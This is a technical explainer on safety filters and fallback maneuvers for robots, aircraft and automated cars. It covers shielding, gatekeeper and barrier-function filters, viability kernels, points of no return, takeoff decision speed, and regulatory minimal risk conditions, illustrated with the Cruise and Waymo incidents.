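Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the nominal action in every state where shielding accepts it, if both use the same backup and gatekeeper's search includes a switch after one step. However, gatekeeper guarantees only that the backup will work at the planned switch, whereas shielding keeps it available at every step. Shielding therefore gives better protection if a fault could force an early switch.

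A shield can check a planner that supplies only its next action, but gatekeeper can look further ahead only if it has a trajectory or a way to predict the planner's later actions.

### Altering the planner's action

Shielding and gatekeeper either pass the nominal action or replace it with the backup. A backup control barrier function instead changes the action as little as possible. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) explains the method step by step.

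The filter simulates what would happen if the backup started now and finds the smallest safety margin, h, along the path. This includes how far inside the terminal safe set the path ends. The states in which h is at least zero form a control invariant set. The filter then chooses the action closest to the planner's proposal that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

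For the car, h is the distance left after full braking, d − v²/10. If α is 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s may hold its speed if the gap is at least 60 m. At 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake fully. The filter therefore intervenes earlier than the shield but more gently. Practical versions apply the condition at many points along the simulated path, which can make the filter somewhat stricter.

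The system never has to execute the backup policy, because the policy only determines which actions are allowed. Chen and colleagues found that a good backup policy can produce a control invariant set close to the largest one possible. A poor policy produces a smaller set and makes the filter intervene more often.

### Computing the backup online

A fixed backup can make a filter intervene unnecessarily. If the car's only backup is to brake in its lane, all these filters will slow it for an obstacle even when it could safely steer into an empty lane. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a predictive safety filter that computes a new backup at every step.

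The filter solves the predictive control problem from the previous section, but its objective is to keep the plan's first action as close as possible to the planner's proposal. If a plan can start with the proposed action, the filter passes that action unchanged.

If the optimizer finds no full-length plan, the filter can use the rest of its previous plan, as a predictive controller does. It solves the problem again over the remaining steps, so it can still move the action closer to the one the planner proposed.

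That protection still depends on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small deviations from the model can make the filter fail and put the system at risk. They add a second optimization problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution, and use it to steer the system back to states where the original filter works. The original filter keeps its hard terminal condition for normal operation.

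Random sampling can replace the optimizer. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, simulate many sequences of actions from the state that the planner's action would lead to. If any of them is safe, the filter accepts the action and stores that sequence as the new backup. Otherwise it uses the previously stored backup. Sampling can miss a safe sequence, so the filter may intervene unnecessarily. The paper therefore bounds the probability that, when the filter intervenes, another random sequence would have been safe. As with the other filters, lasting safety requires the sampled sequences to end in a control invariant set.

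Another option is to prepare several maneuvers and simulate them all in parallel, as Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) do in *Policy Library CBF*. A terminal safe set is hard to construct while a robot is still discovering its surroundings, so their filter can use maneuvers that do not end in one. With such maneuvers, it guarantees safety only for the simulated period.

### A comparison in simulation

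Kim and colleagues compared gatekeeper, shielding and backup barrier functions in two simulated tasks, with five trials of each task from random starting conditions. All three filters used the same backup policy within each task.

In the first task, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor with a safe pocket at the side. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup was to drive to the pocket and wait, or to stay at the goal after reaching it. The second task used a detailed model of a car on a five-lane highway. The car's own lane was clear, another vehicle was moving in the next lane, and the backup was to change to an empty lane beyond that vehicle.

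| Filter | Corridor: steps under the nominal controller | Reached the corridor goal | Highway: steps under the nominal controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |

In the corridor, shielding and barrier functions kept sending the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then continued to the goal, because a later switch to the backup was valid. On the highway, all three filters let the car reach its goal, but it stayed in its own lane throughout only with gatekeeper. Gatekeeper's longer search took 10.86 milliseconds per step in the corridor, compared with 1.31 for shielding. Checking the candidates in parallel reduced gatekeeper's time to 1.30 milliseconds.

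Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". The filters test whether the backup would work, not whether the nominal plan is safe. On the highway, staying in the clear lane was safe, but shielding and barrier functions made the car change lanes because their checks depended on the lane change. gatekeeper reduces this problem by checking a longer stretch of the nominal plan, but it still rejects a safe plan if it finds no valid switch to the backup within its search horizon.

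Gatekeeper's advantage may not be as large on other tasks. The laboratory that developed gatekeeper ran the comparison, and both tasks include situations where an early switch fails but a later one works. A different backup, such as braking within the lane, might have reduced the unnecessary interventions on the highway. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods depend on the quality of the backup, and that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding if its search horizon is too short or its candidate times are too far apart.

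### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety filter that has flown on US fighter aircraft since 2014. The pilot acts as the planner and flies normally, and Auto GCAS takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Even competent pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented, or fix their attention on a target.

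The system locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its projected path with a digital terrain database. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin, it starts the recovery at the last instant that still avoids a collision. Air Combat Command's published design requirements call for the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The trigger is deliberately late because fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, and an earlier one would interfere with ordinary flying.

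The backup maneuver is to roll the wings level and pull up. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe trajectory (The Mobility Forum, *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES*, 2022). Ending on a safe trajectory is a weaker requirement than ending in a terminal safe set, because the aircraft still needs someone to fly it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery over Arizona in May 2016, after a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

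AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official tally of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These tallies are strong evidence that the maneuver works in service, but they do not include unnecessary activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The Air Force extended the system to the F-35 in 2019.

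## Points of no return and states with no fallback

Auto GCAS starts its recovery at the last moment when rolling level and pulling up will still clear the ground. After that moment, this maneuver no longer works, though another might still save the aircraft. Some plans deliberately give up a fallback. For example, a car crossing a railway and an airliner accelerating for takeoff both reach a point after which they can no longer stop safely.

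### The viability kernel and its complement

The viability kernel contains every state from which the system can stay within its limits forever. A system outside the kernel will eventually break a limit whatever it does. If the limit is that a robot must not hit anything, the states outside the kernel are the inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2003) defines these using the motion of both the robot and the obstacles, so an approaching truck can put a slow robot in such a state.

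The region of states from which a collision is unavoidable can look quite unlike the obstacles. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a small airplane flying into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If no action can save the airplane once it is inside, the region includes the whole cave and every state outside from which the airplane cannot avoid entering. A car that stops in a dead-end alley and cannot reverse is stuck, but it is not in the region because it can stay there unharmed.

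Backward reachability computes the kernel by working back from failure. The program first marks all states that break a limit. It then marks every state from which all permitted actions lead to a marked state within one time step, and repeats this until a pass marks nothing new. The unmarked states form the kernel. For the example car at 20 m/s, with one-second steps, the first pass marks every gap under 17.5 m, the distance the car covers in a second of full braking. The next three passes raise this threshold to 30 m, 37.5 m and 40 m. The marking stops there because the car comes to rest after four seconds of braking.

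The computation can also work backward from safe states. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff begin with a car standing still behind a stopped vehicle, which traffic rules allow them to treat as safe. They add the states that can reach this one without a collision in one short step, then the states that can reach those, and so on. If the program stops early, this method misses some safe states, whereas working backward from failure misses some states where a collision is unavoidable.

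Either way, the standard method uses the same kind of grid as the exact terminal sets described earlier, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Engineers therefore compute full kernels only for small models. For example, Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues computed the largest control invariant set for the automatic landing of a simplified DC9-30 airliner, along with the control actions that keep the aircraft inside it.

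### No fallback, or no known fallback

A test that requires less computation tries a few maneuvers, such as braking at different rates, and treats a state as lost if none works. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, points out that this also treats a state as lost when an untested maneuver would have kept the vehicle safe.

Suppose the wall blocks only the example car's own lane and the next lane is empty. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the car cannot stop in time. But it reaches the wall in 1.5 seconds, and steering at 5 m/s² to one side and then back moves it 2.8 m sideways by then. This is just enough to move a 1.8 m wide car from the middle of a 3.5 m lane completely into the next one. A filter whose only backup is braking rejects this state just as it would if barriers closed off both sides. If the filter then brakes, the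 car hits the wall at 10 m/s when it could have steered around the wall.

Kim and colleagues show the difference on a map of states for a simulated robot passing a circular obstacle. The planner aimed for a line on one side of the obstacle, and the backup aimed for a line on the other. The researchers computed the viability kernel from all four state variables and compared it with the states that each filter accepted. Shielding and backup barrier functions rejected many states from which the robot could have safely continued before switching to the backup.

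The last moment to react is uncertain for the same reason. Söntges, Koschi and Althoff, in *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, simulated a car at 20 m/s with a stationary obstacle in its lane. An optimizer found an escape that began 0.72 seconds into the planned motion, but none that began later. They also calculated everywhere a simplified vehicle, more agile than a real one, could go without a collision. If this vehicle reacted at 0.79 seconds or later, it ran out of collision-free positions before the three-second horizon ended, so a real car could not escape either. Neither calculation settles whether the car could escape if it reacted in the 0.07 seconds between these times, during which it travels 1.4 m.

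A system that intervenes only to soften an unavoidable crash should wait until no escape exists, because before then the driver may still be able to avoid the crash. A rule that requires a fallback should apply as soon as no escape is known, since a system can't execute a maneuver it hasn't found. An approver can therefore reasonably treat "no known fallback" as "no fallback" before a segment starts. Once the system is in trouble, it should keep looking for another maneuver while it can, because one may still exist.

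For road traffic, the uncertain region can be small. Pek and Althoff approximate the kernel by the states from which a car can either brake in its lane or change lanes at constant speed. This leaves out states from which the car could stay safe only by braking and steering together. In their urban test, the approximation took less than 0.3 milliseconds to compute, and its edge was never more than 3.1 m from the edge of a larger set that contains every safe state.

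### Points of no return and guaranteed arrival

A point of no return applies to one fallback. On a flight to a remote island with no airport on the way, it is the last point from which the aircraft can return to its departure airport. After passing it, the aircraft can still land at its destination. The pilot James Albright prefers to call this point the "point of safe return".

*Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* (Pek, Koschi and colleagues, 2017) pairs the point of no return with a point of guaranteed arrival. Before the first point and after the second, the method can guarantee safety for an unlimited time. Between them is a "safety-critical passageway", where the vehicle could collide if other road users break the assumptions behind its plan. The method shortens these passageways before the vehicle sets off.

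The railway crossing from the earlier example has both points. For the car at 20 m/s, the point of no return comes after 0.5 seconds and the point of guaranteed arrival after 0.9 seconds. In the 0.4 seconds between them, the car can get clear of the crossing only by driving on.

*Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking using Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control* (2023) points out that an overtaking car can stay in the other lane indefinitely if there is no oncoming traffic. With oncoming traffic, it has to finish in a limited time and needs a plan for returning to its lane if it cannot.

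Having a place to merge does not guarantee that a car will get there. Pek and Althoff planned two overtaking maneuvers in city traffic, both free of collisions for the plan's 3.5 seconds. One ended at 10.3 m/s, and the other ended 2.7 m further on at 11.1 m/s. Only the slower maneuver left the car able to stop safely if the next vehicle ahead had braked hard. By a rough calculation from their figures, the car has to stop by about the 48.5 m mark if that vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from the start. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car stops at 46.9 m after the slower maneuver and at 50.9 m after the faster one.

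Whether a state has a fallback also depends on what the planner assumes other drivers might do. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, observes that if a planner allows for everything an oncoming car could physically do, it can never safely pass one on a two-lane road, because the other driver might swerve. Koschi instead allows only for everything that traffic rules permit, and widens the prediction when someone breaks them.

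### Takeoff decision speed

An airliner that loses an engine early in its takeoff run can stop on the remaining runway. Later it is too fast to stop, but it can take off on its remaining engines. The crew switch from one fallback to the other at a speed called V1, which they calculate before departure. V1 is the highest speed at which they can start braking and still stop on the runway. From V1, they can also continue the takeoff after an engine failure and reach the required height in the distance available.

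If the runway is too short, there is no speed at which an engine failure leaves both stopping and taking off possible. Suppose a twin-engine aircraft accelerates at 2 m/s² on both engines and 1 m/s² on one, brakes at 3 m/s² and lifts off at 75 m/s. If an engine fails at speed v, then ignoring reaction time and the initial climb, the total runway needed is v²/4 + v²/6 metres to stop and v²/4 + (75² − v²)/2 metres to take off.

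| Runway length | Can stop from speeds up to | Can continue from speeds of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 69 m/s | 57 m/s |
| 1,758 m | 65 m/s | 65 m/s |
| 1,600 m | 62 m/s | 70 m/s |

On the 2,000 m runway, the crew can choose any V1 between 57 and 69 m/s. On the 1,600 m runway, if an engine fails between 62 and 70 m/s, they cannot avoid running off the end. The aircraft accelerates through this range in just under four seconds. With both engines working, it needs about 1,400 m, so the takeoff would pass a check of the nominal plan alone.

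Airline rules close this gap by limiting takeoff weight, since a lighter aircraft accelerates faster and lifts off at a lower speed. The airline may therefore have to carry fewer passengers or less cargo or fuel. The limit is calculated for the failure of one engine and may not be enough if the aircraft is damaged in other ways. In July 2000, a Concorde leaving Paris ran over a strip of metal after passing V1. The damage started a fire and caused two of its four engines to lose thrust. The aircraft was moving too fast to stop and could not stay in the air, and 113 people died.

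On landing, the order is reversed: the crew may still be able to take off again immediately after touchdown, but once they have slowed down they have to stop. *Point of No Return* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports on computer simulations of such late go-arounds. The researcher behind the simulations wanted crews to assess the risk before they arrive, especially if the runway is slippery and the crosswind is strong.

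### The helicopter height-velocity diagram

A helicopter whose only engine fails can glide down in autorotation, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. Near the ground, the pilot uses the rotor's stored energy to soften the landing. This maneuver requires height or forward speed. A helicopter hovering a metre above the ground can settle onto its landing gear, and one hovering at 300 m has time to build up speed as it descends. At heights in between, a hovering helicopter may have neither enough height nor enough speed to land safely.

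A helicopter's height-velocity diagram plots height against airspeed and shades the combinations from which the pilot cannot land safely after the engine fails. For a light single-engine helicopter, the shaded range in a hover typically runs from a few metres up to more than 100 m. Another shaded area covers fast flight very close to the ground, where the pilot has no time to react. People sometimes survive engine failures in these areas, but no maneuver reliably gets them down unharmed.

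A helicopter hovering in the shaded area of the height-velocity diagram leaves the viability kernel as soon as its engine stops. The diagram therefore shows the heights and speeds at which the pilot has no fallback if the engine fails. Pilots usually avoid the area on takeoff by gaining speed close to the ground before they climb, but crews inspecting power lines or winching up casualties may have to hover in it for minutes. In the United States, the manuals of small helicopters give the diagram as performance information, not as an operating limit, so the pilot and the operator decide whether to enter the area.

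### When the gap cannot be avoided

Many gaps can be avoided by giving something up, as the lighter airliner shows, so an approver should first ask for a plan without one. Some gaps will remain. NASA flew the Space Shuttle through "black zones", parts of the ascent in which certain failures left no survivable abort, and some software steps, such as sending a message, can't be undone. A rule that bans gaps would rule out all these plans. The rule can instead require four things, which follow from what makes a gap dangerous.

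The risk grows with the time spent in the gap. If faults that call for the missing fallback occur at an average rate λ, the chance of one during a short gap lasting τ is about λτ. Suppose the example car's brakes lock on average once in 10,000 hours of driving. With a 0.4-second gap, they would strand it on the rails about once in 90 million crossings. At 5 m/s the gap lasts 1.6 seconds, so this would happen four times as often. The system should therefore keep the gap short, but a faster car has to commit earlier. At 20 m/s the driver must commit 40 m before the rails. At 5 m/s the driver can wait until 2.5 m before them and see more of what lies ahead.

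Checks before entry reduce λ because they find existing faults while the fallback still works. They should focus on what the system needs to get across, such as an overtaking car's engine and fuel. A check's result must also stay valid until the system is across. *You Shall Not Pass* (Bauske and Fleig, 2025) notes that overtaking on a country road can require up to 900 m of clear view, while car sensors reach about 250 m. Two cars approaching each other at 100 km/h each close 900 m in 16 seconds but 250 m in 4.5 seconds, so the sensors cannot confirm the whole maneuver will be safe.

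Their assistant therefore intervenes before the driver pulls out. Once a second, it predicts where the two cars will be side by side, which it treats as the point of no return. It also predicts how much clear road the driver will need from there, and displays a warning if map data show that the driver won't be able to see that far. The driver still has to look for oncoming cars. In a driving simulator, 25 people drove more patiently with the assistant, although its predictions were sometimes wrong.

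The far side must be clear before the system enters, or a short gap can last indefinitely. The same assistant warns the driver if there is too little room to merge between the two vehicles ahead. The Highway Code's rule for level crossings has the same purpose. The system must also arrive in a state from which it can stop, as Pek and Althoff's faster car shows.

Some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether the plan is worth it. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* found that a robot that avoids every possible inevitable collision state in a crowd has to stop and wait too often. Its planner instead estimates the probability of a collision and accepts it up to a set level. A person has to choose that level, and the people in the crowd bear the risk. The approval should therefore record which fallback the system gives up and for how long, what it checked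 beforehand, and who accepted the remaining risk.

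## Safe stops and minimal risk conditions in automated driving

An automated car bases its nominal plan on a forecast of what other road users will probably do. The forecast is usually right, but a vehicle in the next lane may cut in or brake hard without warning, so the car needs a fallback for when the forecast is wrong. Researchers have built planners that compute one several times a second. Regulators specify the state the fallback should leave the car in, which they have usually called the minimal risk condition. It is a stable, stopped state for a car that cannot continue its trip. Two incidents in San Francisco, in 2023 and 2025, showed that stopping is not always enough.

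### Fail-safe trajectories

The planner in Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) uses two forecasts of the vehicle ahead. The first is that vehicle's most likely path, which the planner uses to compute a comfortable trajectory for the next five seconds. The second is the set of all places that vehicle could reach, assuming its acceleration is limited and it doesn't reverse or leave the road. The planner also computes an emergency maneuver that avoids this entire set. The automated car follows the comfortable trajectory only while it has such a maneuver. If the planner can't find a new emergency maneuver, the car carries out the one it already has.

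A simulation tested the method with recorded traffic from a Los Angeles highway. The automated car started 37 m behind a slower vehicle and moved left to pass it. After 4.5 seconds, the other vehicle moved left too. When the planner used only the most likely path, the two vehicles crashed. With an emergency maneuver in reserve, the automated car avoided the collision.

However, the emergency maneuver had to avoid every possible movement for only one second. Even at the simulation's braking limit of 10 m/s², a car needs two seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so the check could end while the car was still moving.

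Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, added a condition on the final state. The maneuver must end in an invariably safe set, which contains the states from which the car can stay clear of every legal movement of other road users for an unlimited time. This is a terminal safe set that changes from moment to moment as the traffic moves. Their method works as follows:

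1. A planner of any kind proposes an intended trajectory.
2. The checker predicts every place that other road users could legally reach.
3. It finds the time-to-react, the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car is still in the invariably safe set.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the predicted places and ends in the invariably safe set.
5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to the time-to-react, with the fail-safe trajectory ready to follow it. If not, the car continues with the last pair of trajectories that passed.

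The safety proof uses induction, as in model predictive shielding, and starts from a stationary car. A car that has started a fail-safe trajectory can return to normal driving as soon as a new intended trajectory passes the check.

The planner in step 4 first tries braking alone, since passengers prefer this to swerving. If braking is not enough, it tries a lane change, which can still avoid a collision when it is too late to stop, provided the next lane is free.

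The guarantee covers only legal movements by other road users, so it does not protect a passenger from a driver who runs a red light. If a crash happens, Pek and Althoff say, the car's operator can show that someone else broke a traffic rule, which may settle who is to blame. In their earlier paper on invariably safe sets, they also assume redundant hardware and exclude software errors from the analysis.

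### Tests on the road

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. For one, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle without reacting to it. The fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds and stopped the car just in front of the dummy.

In another experiment, a vehicle cut in front of the BMW and braked hard, and the BMW, travelling at 12.6 m/s, swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a pedestrian into the next lane and then stopped, reaching a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest in any experiment. The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments. However, the vehicle that cut in existed only in software, and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movement, so the experiments show that a real car can follow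 these trajectories but show less about how well its sensors would detect real hazards.

A fallback planner could also be safe but intervene too often to be useful. To test for this, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17 km route into Munich in afternoon traffic. They then ran the checker on the recordings, treating the driver's current action as the intended trajectory. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) would have required the fail-safe trajectory. They examined each of these interventions by hand.

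| Why the check failed | Checks | Was an intervention justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Measurements of the surroundings were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The optimizer failed in a safe situation | 14 | No |
| A vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

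More than half of the interventions were unnecessary, although better maps and traffic rules could prevent most of those. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The software ran on recordings, so the test cannot show how drivers behind the car would have reacted to the extra braking.

### Road users the car cannot see

A forecast of every legal movement must include people and vehicles hidden from the sensors. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) mentions three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a truck or an SUV blocked a Waymo car's view of another road user. The paper's planner keeps a candidate trajectory only if it avoids the predicted paths of all visible road users and the car can brake safely from the end of the trajectory even if a hidden vehicle appears.

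Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners by simulating a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s. They ran the simulation with and without a stationary vehicle just beyond the crest. Near the crest, the car's view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, it can stop within 15 m only from about 11 m/s or less.

A planner that considered only visible vehicles could not stop in time. Adding a safety filter prevented the crash, but it did not intervene for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not the hidden vehicle was there. If the road was clear, the car accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The third planner tested whether the fallback would still work at later points on each candidate trajectory. It slowed down early, stopped in time for the hidden vehicle and never triggered the filter.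 The simulation had only one lane and assumed perfect detection within the car's view. Even so, it shows that a planner can avoid much of the harsh braking by considering the fallback when choosing the nominal plan.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review planners that prepare for several outcomes. When another vehicle might cut in, such a planner computes one opening stretch that works whether or not it does, followed by a separate branch for each case. The planner can delay selecting a branch until the other vehicle's behavior is clear. Covering every combination of events would make the number of branches grow exponentially, so planners include only some of them, and the safety guarantee covers only those. The guarantee extends beyond the planning horizon only if each branch ends in a control invariant set.

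According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers mostly handle faults inside the car by having it switch to a prepared fallback when it detects one. For example, one group tested a "blind safe stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors, for a car that has lost all external positioning in a power failure. Zheng and colleagues add that researchers rarely connect such fallbacks to the regulators' definition of a minimal risk condition.

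### How the rules define a safe stop

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, note that the standard lists stopping in the lane as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

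UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, made a controlled stop legally required for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The system must ask the driver to take over when needed. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². In the original version of the rule, the car stopped in its own lane.

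The original speed limit for these systems was 60 km/h, from which a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in about 35 m. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed, the car covers 360 m during the ten-second wait for the driver and another 160 m while braking. Because the driver may never respond, the system must be able to drive safely over the whole distance, so its fallback begins with the request to the driver, before the car starts to brake.

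The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, amended in March 2026, covers fully automated vehicles, which may have no driver to take over. In the wording that Brettin and colleagues quote, the vehicle minimizes risk by stopping "in a safe condition", which the regulation equates with the minimal risk condition. Brettin and colleagues avoid the word "safe" because the option with the least risk may still be riskier than society accepts. For example, a car that has lost power in the middle lane of a motorway may have no better option than to stop there, but its passengers are still in danger.

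The UN texts of 2026 use "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary from a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a proposal in May replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table of the draft regulation with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Minimal" implies that no available option carried less risk, while "mitigated" implies only that the fallback reduced the risk. The new term describes a stop in a bad place more accurately, but taken literally it sets a lower standard.

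Each manufacturer's safety case, its documented argument that the system is safe, will largely determine how strict the new rules are in practice. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group told a UN meeting in March that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

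The draft, numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object by 30 January 2027. If adopted, it will enter into force on that date for parties that have neither objected nor opted out of applying it from then.

Manufacturers would have to report cases in which the driving system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. SAE's comment *ADS* (2026) pointed out in April that the draft did not require a report if the car reached that condition in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe stopping place or require a report if the stop led to conflicts with other traffic. The drafters changed the fallback requirements again in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the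 draft*, so the final text may treat such stops differently. If it does not, regulators could receive few reports about the stops they most need to study, those that went as designed but put people in danger.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car therefore moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching about 7 mph, before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

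Pulling over would have made sense after a minor side impact, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But someone was under this car, so it should have stayed where it first stopped. The guarantee for a backup maneuver applies only to the state from which the planner checked it, and the Cruise software had the wrong state. A fail-safe trajectory would be just as dangerous if the planner's state estimate omitted the person under the car.

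The crash also began when a driver knocked a pedestrian into the next lane, an event that a forecast of legal movements would not include. A planner cannot prepare a separate maneuver for every such event, but after any collision it can require strong evidence that nobody is under or against the car before the car moves again.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. This makes the same injury less likely, but a stopped car may block a lane when nobody is hurt. Whether the car should stay stopped or move depends on which danger is present, and a car with damaged or blocked sensors may be unable to tell which one it faces.

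### The Waymo blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo said its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer blocked intersections.

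Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one car at one dark signal, since the delay is short and other drivers can go around it. The trouble came from many cars doing this at once. Suppose a company has 20 remote workers who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If the fleet normally sends 10 a minute, cars seldom wait long. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait five minutes.

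Each of those cars could pass a test in which it reached a dark signal alone, asked for help and received it. Such a test would not reveal the problem, because a worker is free to help. The stopped cars can also block one another and the crews sent to move them. An approver therefore has to check what happens when a shared cause makes many cars use the same fallback at once.

### Moving a stopped car again

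A stop in a bad place can be treated as temporary. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that most research on minimal risk conditions covers events only until the car comes to rest, and that current rules contain little about what should happen next. The EU rule they quote allows a fully automated car to leave the condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Under German rules, a remote supervisor reviews the maneuvers the car proposes for returning to traffic. Switzerland requires a driver on site if the car cannot move off by itself.

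In the Cruise crash, confirming that the cause of the stop had gone would not have been enough, because the software had misidentified the cause. A check before moving should also cover the people and objects around the car, including anyone underneath.

Kröger and Brettin describe the choices facing a remote operator when a car has stopped in a motorway lane. The car can stay there, rejoin the traffic or drive slowly to the shoulder. Staying exposes it to fast traffic, but moving is also risky. The connection may fail halfway, leaving the car in a worse position, or the original fault may make it swerve into another lane. Drivers already going around the stopped car may not expect it to move. In some cases, every option may be unacceptable.

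One study lists nearly 30 reasons for a car to stop and examines five of them in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. Many of the resulting scenarios ended with the car returning to traffic for a while, sometimes with part of the driving system still faulty. The sessions did not estimate how often such cases would occur. The scenarios show that an operator may have to work out a great deal under time pressure, often using data from the vehicle that has just failed and possibly while looking after other cars.

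More redundancy inside the car would reduce the need for these decisions. If a car with a failed sensor or power supply can still drive slowly to a lay-by, it does not have to stop in the lane. But the car must have this ability before the failure occurs, and Kröger and Brettin warn that the extra equipment adds cost and complexity.

### Driving only where a stop is acceptable

A car can avoid some bad stops by never entering places where its fallback would be inadequate. Designers already specify an operational design domain for each automated driving system, meaning the roads, weather and times of day it is built for. Kröger and Brettin propose leaving a road out of this domain if a fallback there would end in an unacceptable position, even if the system can drive the road well.

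Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to remote driving. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site that it cannot handle, so a remote operator steers it through as a fallback. If the connection fails halfway, the car may have no working fallback, because its own driving system was not designed for the site.

In an earlier study, several members of the group simulated a simple fallback in which the car brakes in a straight line whenever it loses the connection. They found that this could be unsafe on an urban road with another vehicle following, given the braking rates and reaction times they assumed. According to BSI Flex 1886, a British guidance document, a straight-line stop is also unlikely to be a low-risk maneuver in many driving situations.

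Brettin and colleagues therefore want the car to carry a separate system that can bring it to an adequate stop without the operator or the connection. The car may enter the construction site only if that system works there. This is easier to guarantee than the connection, which depends on mobile phone masts and network traffic that the manufacturer does not control.

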